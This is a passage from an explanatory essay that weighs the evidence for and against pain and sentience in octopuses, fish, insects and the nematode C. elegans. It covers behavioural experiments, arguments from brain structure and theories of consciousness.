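The evidence that the octopuses valued relief is weaker. Schnell and colleagues point out that Crook needed another control group that received acid before the preferred chamber, as the lidocaine group did, but saline instead of lidocaine before the other chamber. Without that group, nobody can tell how much the lidocaine contributed to the change in preference.

The acid alone might explain the change. An octopus that avoids one end of the tank will tend to spend more time at the other end, whatever happened to it there. Crook had already shown that octopuses avoid a chamber where they spent time after an acid injection, so the ones that received lidocaine may just have been avoiding that chamber. They received lidocaine more than an hour after the acid, so the effects of the acid may also have worn off on their own. The first group in the table does not settle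 this, because those octopuses visited the saline chamber before they had received any acid.

With the missing group, researchers could compare lidocaine directly with saline. If the lidocaine group shifted further towards the second chamber, relief from the acid would be the natural explanation. An equal shift in both groups would give no evidence that the octopuses valued the lidocaine. Crook's nerve recordings make relief plausible, because lidocaine silenced the signal, but they do not show that relief made the octopuses prefer a place. Schnell and colleagues find the avoidance convincing but have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief.

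An animal could learn such a preference from nociceptive signals alone. Mason and Lavery raise this objection about fish, and it would apply even to a perfect version of this experiment. Crook's recordings suggest that the acid gave the octopuses a lasting signal to learn from.

### Drugs that act in the brain

These experiments differ in how far they separate pain from nociception. Nociceptor recordings, withdrawal by severed arms and lidocaine's effect on grooming do not separate them at all, because each could be the same in an animal that felt nothing. Signals that reach the brain, and descending control from it, rule out a purely local reflex but not unfelt processing in the brain. Crook's avoidance result goes furthest, because it shows that harm changed the octopuses' later choices. It distinguishes a lasting aversive state from a reflex, but this does not quite separate pain from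 nociception.

Rodents avoid a chamber where they have experienced the effects of formalin or acetic acid. According to *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, clonidine and timolol prevented this avoidance at doses that did not reduce the animals' nociceptive responses. Blocked sensation or general sedation should have weakened those responses too, so neither explains the result well. The drugs seem to have affected either how bad the experience was or how well the animals learned from it. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the drugs disrupt learning about harmless things.

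Nobody appears to have done this with an invertebrate, and there are few established drugs to try. Copio, Schulz and Ragsdale (2026) write in *Assessing local anesthesia in Octopus bimaculoides to provide analgesia* that effective pain management in cephalopods remains largely unstudied. Schnell and colleagues describe promising results in bobtail squid with three drugs that travel through the whole body, two of which act mainly on the brain and spinal cord in mammals. But the treatment also affected the excitability of the squid's sensory nerves, so it may have weakened the signals before they reached the brain. If a drug stopped a squid or an octopus from avoiding the acid chamber but left its grooming, nerve signals and other learning intact, that would be much better evidence of pain than the lidocaine results.

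## Arguments from brain structure, and where they fail

Tracing a harm signal into an animal's brain does not show whether the brain turns the signal into a feeling. Many researchers have tried to answer this question from anatomy, by identifying what produces feeling in the human brain and then looking for it in a fish, a crab or a bee.

An argument for feeling goes like this:

- In humans, structure S is enough to produce feeling.
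- Animal X has S, or something that does the same work.
- So animal X probably feels.

An argument against feeling needs a different premise about S:

- Feeling requires S, or something that does the same work.
- Animal X has neither.
- So animal X probably does not feel.

Arguments that a brain structure is necessary for feeling need different evidence from arguments that it is sufficient. If people stop feeling when they lose the structure, then people need it, but it might not be enough without the rest of the brain. To show that it is enough, researchers would have to find people who still feel after losing nearly everything else. Other animals may also have a substitute for a structure that people need. For example, people need lungs to take in oxygen, but fish use gills.

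### No cortex, no pain

In 2002 the neuroscientist James Rose gave an influential argument that fish cannot feel pain. He wrote that behaviour is not the same as experience, that people need the cerebral cortex to be aware of sensations, and that fish have neither a cortex nor a homologous structure.

Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, made the argument more specific in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2015), which lists the features of the mammalian cortex that he thinks pain requires. The human cortex has about 200 specialised areas, with strong connections running both ways between them. Some areas contain maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the skin. The neurons lie in layers, and narrow columns of connected neurons run across the layers. Key thinks this arrangement lets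 the cortex process the details of a stimulus separately and still combine them into one experience. He argues that an animal must have these features "or their functionally analogous counterparts" to feel pain. In fish, the region that probably corresponds to the cortex has no layers, visual signals spread diffusely across it, and Key found no evidence of columns.

He also describes experiments on fish without a forebrain. They flee from nets and electric shocks about as well as other fish, and many still learn to avoid a shock, although more slowly. These results are a good reason not to treat escape as evidence of pain, but they do not show that an intact fish feels nothing. A person's hand also pulls away from a hot plate without help from the cortex, and the person still feels the burn.

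Key has a more direct argument, based on rats. Rats lick a paw injected with formalin even after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, but in one set of experiments morphine reduced the licking only when the forebrain was still connected. Morphine therefore seems to act on something in the forebrain, which Key suggests is the feeling. But morphine also weakens tail withdrawal in rats with severed spinal cords, so its effects are a poor guide to where feeling arises.

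Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, disputes the premise about humans. In *Where is pain in the brain?* (2016), he accepts that pain signals reach the cortex but denies that this shows the cortex produces pain. Removing S1 and S2, the main areas of cortex that receive signals from the body, may strengthen or weaken people's pain but does not abolish it. Stimulating pain-related areas of the cortex rarely causes pain, and epileptic seizures almost never begin with pain. By contrast, damage to the cortex has striking effects on sight, hearing, smell and touch.

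Much of the evidence that conscious experience depends on the cortex comes from vision, and it may not extend to pain. People who lose the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing, but nobody has found an area of cortex whose loss abolishes pain in the same way. Pain may not depend on the cortex, or it may depend on so many areas that losing one or two is not enough to abolish it. The evidence from injuries is consistent with both explanations.

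Other replies allow the cortex a larger role. Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals*, conclude only that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex, so it could still be necessary. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, sides with Key about fish but concedes that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw pain. He thinks the need for a cortex is obvious only if "pain" means something one explicitly knows one is feeling. Raw pain would still be unpleasant, so a fish that had it would be sentient.

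Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, defends the comparison between species with a principle from engineering, that structure determines function. Key points out that in vertebrates from fish to humans, smell depends on the olfactory bulbs, and walking or swimming depends on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. The principle works well among vertebrates because they inherited these structures from a common ancestor, but it is a poor guide to other animals, since flies can smell without an olfactory bulb.

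The result also depends on which structure one starts with. *No cortex, no cry* (Dinets, 2016) applies Key's method to nociceptors instead of the cortex and gets the opposite answer about fish. Nociceptors are a bad choice because they work in anaesthetised patients who feel nothing. But that objection relies on evidence about which human structures matter for pain, and Devor argues that this evidence is also unclear for the cortex.

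### Birds and the crow recordings

The forebrains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, according to *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*. Birds do not have a layered cortex like ours, but Key accepts that they have the machinery for consciousness, because separate regions of their forebrain seem to act like cortical layers, with columns working across them. Later anatomical research supports him. In *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) describe a study that found repeated, column-like circuits in the sensory areas of pigeons and barn owls.

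In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues reported recordings from neurons in a region of the crow forebrain that works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes how they trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint stimulus. After a short delay, a cue showed the crow how to answer, so it could not prepare a movement while looking. Because the stimulus was at the limit of what the crows could see, they sometimes missed it and sometimes reported one that was not there.

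Some of the crow's neurons responded about 225 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and their activity varied with the strength of the stimulus. Between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, according to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, the activity of many neurons instead matched what the crow was going to report. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, emphasises that this later activity matched neither the physical stimulus nor the planned movement. He concludes that brains unlike those of mammals can carry out the computations for consciousness in a similar way to primate brains.

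*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) offers a more cautious interpretation, that the neurons tracked the crows' decisions about whether a stimulus was there. This objection is sound because people with blindsight also make correct decisions about things they say they do not see, so a neural signal of a decision is not necessarily a signal of an experience. The recordings show that a forebrain without a layered cortex can perform a task that scientists associate with conscious sight in primates, but they do not show that the crows felt anything, and they concern sight rather than pain.

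By accepting birds, Key replaces the requirement for a cortex with a requirement for something that works like one. Broom (2016) argues in *Fish brains and behaviour indicate capacity for feeling pain* that fish meet this requirement, because the parts of their brains that control emotion and learning work much like those of mammals, despite their different anatomy. Key, however, looks for functional equivalents of the cortex's layers and columns, so more facts about fish will not settle the disagreement unless he and Broom can agree on how close the match must be.

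### A brain that monitors its own processing

Key later based his argument on computation, which makes it easier to apply to insects. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue that an animal can feel a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this requires forward models, circuits that learn to predict what another circuit will do.

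Suppose that a stimulus S enters a sensory pathway, which produces a response R. A forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of S and makes a prediction P₁ of R. Another region, called a comparator, subtracts the prediction from the actual response:

E₁ = R − P₁

The error E₁ goes back to the model and improves its next prediction, while P₁ goes to the pathway and helps to control it. A higher forward model, which also receives information from the rest of the brain, makes a prediction P₂ of P₁ and learns from its own error:

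E₂ = P₁ − P₂

Key, Zalucki and Brown require both models. One model is not enough, because the human cerebellum uses forward models to control movement, yet people can be conscious without a cerebellum. The two together are not sufficient either. The researchers treat the whole arrangement as a precondition for feeling and do not try to explain what makes its output conscious.

They then look for this arrangement in fruit flies. The nerve cord, which can produce an escape response by itself, has no outside monitor. In the mushroom bodies, paired structures that insects use for learning and memory, some dopamine neurons do compare incoming harm signals with the mushroom body's own output, and the difference trains the fly to avoid a smell. But these neurons combine signals about harm and smell, and they are part of the pathway rather than outside it.

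The other main candidate is the fan-shaped body, part of a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain called the central complex. Its lower layers respond to electric shocks. When researchers silenced some of the neurons in these layers, flies avoided shocks less, and when they activated the neurons with light, flies behaved as if avoiding a shock. Key, Zalucki and Brown think the fan-shaped body controls movement and does not produce pain. Their reason is that flies also need it to avoid a smell they have learned to associate with shock, even when no shock is present and a person would feel no pain.

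A person who expects a shock might well be afraid. The fan-shaped body could similarly contribute to an unpleasant feeling that flies have both during a shock and when they expect one. Its role in learned avoidance is therefore evidence only against a feeling specific to shock.

The premise about humans has a more general weakness. Key, Zalucki and Brown point out that damage to the relevant areas of the human cortex disrupts pain, but someone who thinks pain depends on sharing information across the brain would expect the same result. To show that pain depends on the forward models, researchers would have to disrupt the models' predictions while leaving the other functions of those areas intact.

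Another question is how closely an insect's brain must match the model. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe how a fly's brain uses a copy of its own movement commands to cancel the apparent motion of the scene when the fly turns. Insects do, in a broad sense, predict the effects of their own activity, but they apparently lack two levels of models devoted to harm signals, with a comparator that receives a complete copy of the output it is checking. A brain could learn from incomplete copies, though less accurately, and it is unclear why feeling should require the accurate version. Key, Zalucki and Brown acknowledge that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of the anatomy may be incomplete. They present their conclusion as a challenge to anyone who claims to have shown that insects feel, not as proof that insects do not.

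### Adamo's missing network

The biologist Shelley Adamo also argues that insects probably do not feel pain, but bases this on how human brain areas work together. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, cites experiments on patients with electrodes in their brains. Researchers gave them brief laser pulses and asked them to move as soon as they felt pain. Two areas that process harm signals, the insula and the amygdala, were active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement. Adamo concludes that this early activity is not yet pain, and that pain arises a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combines sensation with emotion and memory.

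In insects, harm signals reach both the mushroom bodies and the central complex, but Adamo found little sign of a network that combines their outputs. Honeybee mushroom bodies can have 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred output neurons, which limits how much information they can send to the rest of the brain. Adamo also reported that no direct connections had been found between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body. In the human cortex, by comparison, the white matter that links different areas makes up 47 per cent of the mass.

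Two years later, Key, Zalucki and Brown cited new anatomical studies that contradicted the claim about direct connections. The studies showed that the fan-shaped body is a major target of the mushroom bodies' output neurons. Adamo had warned that this kind of discovery might happen, because much of the insect brain was poorly understood. It shows that it is risky to infer that an insect lacks a function because nobody has yet found a particular connection. Flies may still lack a pain network, since a few connections may not be enough to form one.

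Researchers also disagree about what the small number of output neurons implies. Adamo sees it as a bottleneck that prevents integration, which would count against feeling. Klein and Barron observe that what people are aware of is much simpler than the processing behind it, so they expect a system for consciousness to reduce a lot of information to a little, which fits well with having few output neurons.

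### The cost of a feeling

Adamo adds an argument from evolution. Neurons use a lot of energy, so insects should not have extra ones for feeling pain unless the benefit outweighs the energy they use. If pain needed only 100 neurons, they would raise the energy use of a fly's brain by 0.1 per cent, assuming the brain has 100,000 neurons. Adamo suspects that pain would need more, since lobsters use about 30 neurons just to maintain two rhythms in the gut. Each extra neuron raises the brain's energy use by a percentage about a million times larger in a fly than in a person.

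Adamo argues that the benefit of feeling may be zero. Engineers have built robots that respond flexibly to damage, and robots whose programmed "emotions" have lasting effects on their behaviour. If such circuits can produce the same behaviour without feeling, natural selection should favour the circuit that needs fewer resources.

A burden of 0.1 per cent is not obviously too much for an insect. By Adamo's figures, the internal neurons of the mushroom bodies make up about 17 per cent of the million neurons in a honeybee's brain, so selection evidently allowed bees to devote much of the brain to learning. The argument also assumes that feeling needs neurons in addition to those that process harm. If feeling is what some kinds of processing are like for the animal, an insect that has the processing needs no extra neurons for the feeling. Adamo partly allows for this by noting that circuits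 can share neurons, but replies that sharing has drawbacks too.

One of Adamo's own examples suggests that the robot argument applies too broadly. Engineers programmed a robotic rat to treat being wet as uncomfortable, and it learned to solve a water maze as laboratory rats do. If the robot's success showed that feeling is unnecessary for the task and therefore unlikely to evolve, it would count against feeling in real rats too. Adamo could reply that rats have the kind of well-connected cortex that pain requires. But then this evolutionary argument adds no independent support to the case against insects, which again depends on the claim that they lack the necessary network.

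### The midbrain and children born without a cortex

The main positive argument starts from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's 2007 proposal that human consciousness depends mainly on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and nearby structures below the cortex. These structures combine information about the surroundings, the body's needs and its movements, and use it to select what to do next. All vertebrates have them, so if they are enough for consciousness, fish are probably conscious.

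Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. He observed five of these children and described behaviour that seemed to express emotions. Animal Ethics adds that such children can have absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness, so they seem to have some awareness at other times.

Key, Zalucki and Brown object that Merker recorded impressions and did not test the children's senses systematically or analyse images of their brains. Merker himself acknowledged that such children often keep parts of the cortex. Those remnants might explain their behaviour, especially since a young brain can reorganise itself after damage. Some of the children's responses might also be reflexes. To make the case convincing, researchers would need to find children whose scans showed no working cortex and whose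 behaviour went well beyond anything that occurs without feeling.

The children cannot report what they feel, so observers have to infer their feelings from behaviour, as with a crab. Their human brains make the inference much stronger than it is for a crab, but they do not provide the evidence the argument most needs, which is a report of feelings from a person without a cortex.

Key, Zalucki and Brown base a further objection on vision. In rodents and monkeys, removing the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain that handles vision, has only modest effects on sight, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. This is good evidence against locating conscious sight in the midbrain, but Devor's evidence suggests that pain may not depend on the same structures.

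Research on anaesthesia provides some support for Merker. Mashour and Alkire found that basic consciousness returned after anaesthesia with the activation of structures below the cortex and only limited involvement of the cortex. But these structures may be necessary for experience because they wake the brain up, without producing the experience themselves.

### From the midbrain to the bee

In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), the philosopher Colin Klein and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron extend Merker's argument to insects. They argue that the insect brain does the same kind of work as the vertebrate midbrain and may therefore support experience too. For example, they compare the central complex with the part of the midbrain that directs an animal's movements towards things around it.

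Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, replies that no plausible theory locates experience in the midbrain. He thinks that if processing like the midbrain's were enough for experience, any animal with a central nervous system would have it. He also warns that comparing anatomy across groups as distant as insects and mammals supports only weak inferences. The same warning applies to arguments against insect feeling, which is why Key went on to look for computations. It also fits Sober's result that human feelings don't support the conclusion that a bee has feelings if the neural machinery is different.

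Klein and Barron's 2025 theory depends less on Merker's anatomy. They begin with the problem of a foraging bee, who must collect nectar and pollen, avoid predators and keep enough energy to fly home. The value of each goal depends on her hunger and the colony's needs, and the reward comes only after a long series of actions. They propose that her brain contains a phenomenal interface, a system that converts information from the senses, the body and memory into a common form and then estimates the expected value of each possible action for several goals at once. A separate process chooses between the actions.

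In insects, they think, the central complex and the mushroom bodies form this interface. The central complex separates a bee's own movement from movement in the world and keeps her on course. The mushroom bodies and their chemical signals attach learned values to things, and hunger changes those values. The result is a representation of the world from the bee's position, in which some things are good for her and others bad. The interface does not reduce everything to one scale, as Cabanac's common currency of pleasure does.

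A sceptic can accept this whole description of what the bee's brain does and still doubt that the bee feels anything. "Value" here means expected reward, and a system can calculate that without enjoying anything. Klein and Barron do not claim to prove that bees feel. They assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is enough for consciousness, then try to describe those structures. They compare this with the work of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity. But Morgan could test his explanation by breeding flies and counting the offspring, while Klein and Barron have no comparable way to check whether an animal with an interface feels anything.

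They also use the theory to set a lower limit. They exclude slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots because these solve their problems in different ways, even if a loose description makes them sound alike. The limit depends on the exact transformation that the interface performs, which they call π and say is still unknown, so nobody can be sure whether bees are above the limit.

### Mapped senses

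In another positive argument, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt propose that an animal is conscious if its brain maps several senses and combines the maps into one image of its surroundings, and if it can learn complex new actions from good and bad outcomes. Insects meet both conditions. Using these conditions, Feinberg and Mallatt estimate that consciousness first appeared between about 580 and 520 million years ago.

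Key, Zalucki and Brown answer that maps alone do not produce experience. Maps of different bodily senses converge in the spinal cord of mammals, which presumably feels nothing. They make the same point about the midbrain of fish, but Merker would dispute the assumption that fish midbrains do not feel, so the spinal cord is the better example. Feinberg and Mallatt can exclude the spinal cord without giving up their theory, because its maps cover only bodily senses and they require an image that combines different senses such as vision and hearing. They would still have to explain why adding more senses to a map would produce experience.

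### What theories of consciousness imply for a bee

Each of these arguments depends on a view of what produces consciousness in people. The main theories differ on whether bees are conscious, and most don't fully settle the question.

| Theory | What it requires | What it implies for a bee |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A system that makes selected information available across the brain | No clear answer. Tye argues that bees have such a system, but the scarcity of output neurons counts against it |
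| Higher-order | A brain that represents its own mental states | Probably not conscious. No clear answer if very simple self-monitoring is enough |
| Integrated information | A system that generates more information as a whole than its parts do separately | Probably conscious to some degree, but nobody can calculate how much |
| Midbrain | A system that combines the senses, bodily needs and movement to select actions | Conscious, if the central complex and mushroom bodies work in the relevant way |

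The uncertainty about the workspace comes from how its supporters describe it. If a workspace has to be a network of human frontal and parietal cortex, a bee lacks one. But Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main architects, describes it more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* quotes him as writing that it would not surprise him if all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had evolved the same sort of workspace. He does not mention insects there, but his description does not clearly exclude them.

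It is also unclear what higher-order theories imply about bumblebees. When safe flowers become hard to tell from dangerous ones, bumblebees switch to flowers that are safe but less rewarding, which avoids the difficult judgement. They might be monitoring their own uncertainty, or they might just have learned that the less rewarding flowers never bring an attack.

Supporters of integrated information theory express integration as a number, Φ. *Conscious birds* notes that calculating Φ for a complex brain is so difficult that researchers need a substitute measure. The theory also concerns experience in general, so even a high value would not show that any of a bee's experiences are unpleasant. Workspace and higher-order theories have the same limitation. Midbrain theories address sentience more directly because they give bodily needs and values a central role.

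Animal data have not yet distinguished between the theories either. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* reports that the evidence from birds fits both global workspace theory and integrated information theory.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment that tested these two theories against each other in people, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Activity there did last that long, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony. Supporters of global workspace theory had predicted a second burst of activity at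 the front of the brain when the picture disappeared. This was mostly absent, although the frontal cortex did carry some information about what people saw.

The experiment's results conflicted with parts of both theories but refuted neither. They are little help in judging whether bees are sentient. The researchers varied what people saw and for how long, but did not compare seeing something with not seeing it, and they looked mainly at the cortex. They did not test whether a different kind of brain could produce experience, or what makes an experience unpleasant.

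### Why counting neurons settles little

Counting neurons doesn't avoid these disputes, because what neurons do evidently matters more than how many there are. About four fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people born without one are still conscious. A bee has only about one neuron for every 86,000 in a human brain, but that alone doesn't make feeling unlikely.

Bigger animals also need more neurons for reasons unrelated to feeling. They have more muscle to control and more skin to monitor, so their brains repeat the same circuits many times. Animal Ethics cites a comparison by Chittka and Niven in which moose showed 22 distinct behaviours and honeybees 59. The exact numbers mean little because observers may have divided up the two animals' behaviour differently, but the comparison does not suggest that larger brains always produce more varied behaviour.

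A few neurons can form only a few kinds of circuit, so a small number does impose some limit. In computer simulations, 12 neurons were enough for a simple visual sorting task and a few hundred for basic numerical abilities. Nobody knows how many neurons feeling requires, because nobody knows which circuits it needs. Supporters of integrated information theory would expect a low minimum, and supporters of global workspace theory a higher one. Klein and Barron think an insect brain is large enough for feeling. Adamo, who thinks insects probably feel no pain, considers their lack of connections more important than their small number of neurons.

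### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A complete wiring diagram records every neuron in a nervous system and the junctions between them. In 2023, researchers published one for the brain of a fruit fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and half a million junctions. The 2024 diagram of an adult fly's brain has some 50 million junctions.

These diagrams are very useful for testing arguments against sentience. Adamo made claims about missing connections before either diagram existed, as did Key, Zalucki and Brown. Researchers can now trace harm signals from neuron to neuron and check whether any region receives a full copy of them from outside the main pathway. The larva's diagram shows many loops, most densely among the neurons that enter and leave the mushroom bodies. These loops make it harder to describe the brain as a chain from stimulus to response, but they are not enough to answer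 Key, Zalucki and Brown, who already allow for feedback in the fly brain.

A wiring diagram does not show which connections are active or what state the brain is in. Sinmez and colleagues explain that neurons also release chemicals that spread to distant cells, and that the same network can work differently depending on which chemicals are present. In one experiment they describe, researchers disrupted the receptors for two such chemicals, oxytocin and vasopressin, in one group of neurons in adult mice. The mice attacked intruders less, and a pattern of activity that had kept the aggressive state going disappeared, though the neurons' overall activity and their responses to the intruder changed only modestly. Someone looking only at the wiring could easily have missed the difference.

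Key, Zalucki and Brown leave chemicals such as serotonin out of their model because these take seconds to act, which is too slow to explain the first stab of pain. But an ache can last for hours, and the anxious state in crayfish depends on serotonin. If insects have lasting bad feelings, these chemicals are an obvious place to look for the cause.

Even a complete wiring diagram with all the chemicals and activity added would not identify the feelings. To learn which activity in a diagram of a human brain goes with pain, scientists would still need people to report when they were in pain. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nematode since the 1980s and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

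### The weakest steps

The premise about humans is the weakest part of these arguments, because every later step depends on it. Merker and Key could agree about every neuron in a crab's brain and still disagree about whether the crab feels. Merker could conclude that it may well feel, because its brain combines the senses with bodily needs to select actions, while Key could conclude that it does not, because its brain has no forward models of its own processing. More evidence about crab anatomy would not settle the matter, since they disagree about what produces feeling in people.

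Researchers must also choose how finely to describe the structure. A bee has no midbrain in the anatomical sense, but it has a system that corrects for its own movement and selects actions. It is unknown whether that system performs Klein and Barron's π. A description that is too loose includes a room-cleaning robot, and one that is too detailed excludes crows, or people who were born blind and whose brains combine the senses differently. Many descriptions avoid both mistakes, but only some of them include the bee. Researchers cannot choose between them by checking which animals feel, because that is what they are trying to find out.

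It is also unsafe to infer that an animal lacks a function because it lacks the structure that performs it in humans, but researchers can do more to test this inference. Crabs have no visual cortex, yet we know they see because they respond to things they could detect only by sight. There is no equally direct test for feeling. But if a theory specifies the function precisely enough, biologists can at least look for another structure that performs it, as they did when they found the connection between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body.

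An argument that depends on all three steps accumulates the doubts about each. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that pain requires self-monitoring. If it does, they are 70 per cent confident that Key, Zalucki and Brown describe it at the right level of detail. If both are true, they are 80 per cent confident that crabs lack it. The probability that all three steps are correct is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39 per cent. Crabs might still feel nothing for some other reason, but this argument alone would not make that more likely than not.

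## Worms, jellyfish and other animals with few neurons or no brain

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic worm, has nociceptors, reacts more slowly to heat after a dose of morphine, and learns to avoid smells it has encountered together with acid. Many people who think that crabs can feel pain would not say the same of this worm. Anyone who treats such findings as evidence of feeling in crabs has to say whether they are also evidence of feeling in the worm, and why.

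### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria and lives for two or three weeks. Nearly every adult is a hermaphrodite with exactly 302 neurons, and biologists have named each one. Many of the neurons connect in the nerve ring, a loop of fibres around the throat that serves as the worm's brain. Researchers can explain some of the worm's behaviour neuron by neuron, because they can destroy a single neuron with a laser and see what the worm can no longer do.

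Brown and Birch describe how a worm decides whether to cross a harmful strip of copper ions or fructose to reach diacetyl, a smell that usually means food. Two neurons called AWA detect the diacetyl, and their signals drive the worm forward. Another pair, ASH, detects the fructose, and its signals make the worm turn back. Other neurons, sometimes only one, add these signals together, giving some more weight than others, and the total determines which way the worm goes. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop between ASH and a neuron called RIM strengthens the signal to turn back. Hunger seems to suppress this loop, which makes a hungry worm more likely to cross.

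Only two pairs of neurons guide the worm towards airborne smells, so one smell can interfere with the detection of another and make the worm's choices inconsistent. There is no sign that the worm represents the food itself, since diacetyl attracts it directly even though diacetyl is not food.

### The eight criteria applied to the worm

Two philosophers have applied the eight criteria to the worm, with different results. Kristin Andrews thinks it meets four: nociceptors, integrative brain regions, responses to painkillers, and associative learning. An online version of *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (Quaid, 2025), a summary of her argument, includes her evidence for each. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, counts only three, because she thinks the worm has no integrative brain region.

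Nobody disputes the nociceptors. ASH is one, and much of what biologists know about how nociceptors work comes from this worm.

The disagreement about integration is harder to resolve. Andrews cites a recent map of the nerve ring, in which separate circuits carry sensory information to a place where it comes together before the worm acts. The entomologist Meghan Barrett agrees with Irvine that the worm fails this criterion, and adds that a lack of research doesn't explain this, because biologists have the worm's complete wiring diagram. Barrett thinks adult insects clearly pass. The diagram shows where signals meet, but not how much combining the criterion requires. The worm combines information from several senses, so Andrews and Irvine seem to disagree more about what counts as an integrative region than about the wiring.

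The next criterion, a pathway from the nociceptors to such a region, also depends on whether the nerve ring counts as one. If it does, the worm meets the criterion, because the fibres of its ASH nociceptors run into the ring.

Morphine makes worms slower to react to heat, with larger doses slowing them more. Irvine (2020) reports in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* that worms also have their own opioid system, which weakens their reactions to harm when food is present. In this respect, worms are more like people than insects are, since insects have no opioid receptors. Irvine thinks that every animal with a system for detecting harm probably also has a way to reduce that system's activity. If so, nearly every animal with nociceptors will respond to some drug that reduces nociception, and finding such a drug adds little evidence of pain beyond the presence of nociceptors.

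In 2021, Birch and colleagues were not convinced that the worm's apparent motivational trade-off at the copper strip was a real one, because one reflex seemed merely to inhibit another. Andrews leaves this criterion out of her count. She and Irvine don't credit the worm with flexible self-protection either, though an animal with no limbs could hardly groom or guard a wound even if it felt pain. In 2020, Irvine knew of no comparable experiment on whether worms value a painkiller.

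The worm's learning is more impressive. Irvine describes an experiment in which Amano and Maruyama paired a smell with acid, and worms then avoided the smell for up to 24 hours, a substantial part of their short lives. Worms can also learn about tastes, temperatures and oxygen levels. Researchers have also looked for relief learning, in which an animal comes to approach a smell that arrives just as something harmful stops. They have found it in fruit flies but so far not in worms.

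Birch's group has since suggested a stricter criterion for learning. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, would no longer count simple conditioning in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm. This would exclude the worm's clearest success, which is learning about a smell that is present together with acid.

### Irvine's use of the worm

In her 2020 paper, Irvine assumes that the worm has no experiences, which she concedes may beg the question. On that assumption, anything the worm does in response to harm can happen without pain. She reviews 14 indicators that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014, many of which overlap with the eight criteria. The only one she approves without qualification is avoiding a place where something harmful happened.

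Irvine fully accepts only one indicator, learned avoidance of places. She accepts it because it requires a memory of places, whereas a worm can avoid a smell by moving from where it is stronger to where it is weaker. She relies on Klein and Barron's view that consciousness depends on a model of the animal in its surroundings. In a 2006 experiment, goldfish learned which parts of a tank delivered shocks, avoided them to a degree that depended on the size of the shock, and remembered for at least a day. Mason and Lavery also try to remove weak indicators, but they reject the avoidance of places where fish received shocks.

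Irvine also explains how weak indicators came to seem strong. Many come from research on mammals, where scientists already assumed that the animals could feel pain and wanted to know when they were in pain, or how much. For example, laboratory staff score changes in a rat's eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. The scores are useful because pain and nociception usually rise and fall together in rats. But the facial changes are much like a reflex, so the scores would be poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all. Researchers who apply a measure like this to crabs are using it to answer that second question, whether the animal can feel pain, rather than when or how much.

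This is the most useful part of her critique because it holds whether or not worms feel anything. The contrast with the worm is less decisive. As Brown and Birch point out, nobody can rule out that worms are sentient. Even if they are not, a marker that worms meet may still be more common in animals that feel than in animals that do not.

### Andrews's trilemma

When Birch and colleagues graded the evidence in 2021, they treated high confidence in three criteria as "substantial evidence" of sentience. By Andrews's count the worm qualifies, although many scientists presume that it is unconscious. Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, sees three ways to respond:

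- accept that the worm is conscious
- reject the markers that it meets
- stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

Irvine comes close to the second, though she would rather improve the markers than drop them. Andrews chooses the third, arguing that the method can hardly ever give a negative answer. Lacking a marker, such as a central nervous system, counts against an animal only if we know that consciousness requires that marker, and we don't. Biologists also keep finding new candidate markers. For instance, the worm has a chemical related to oxytocin. Oxytocin affects social bonding and learning in people, and the worm's version affects learning and mating. Andrews (2022) concludes in *All Animals are Conscious* that anyone who investigates an animal is almost certain to find evidence that it is conscious, even if it is a sponge, which has no neurons.

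She proposes that scientists assume for now that all animals are conscious and study what they perceive, what matters to them and how their experiences differ. This research could eventually produce a secure theory of consciousness, and only then could scientists say which animals are conscious. In her view, concentrating on complex mammalian brains has held the science back, much as biologists would have learned less about genes if they had ignored flies and worms.

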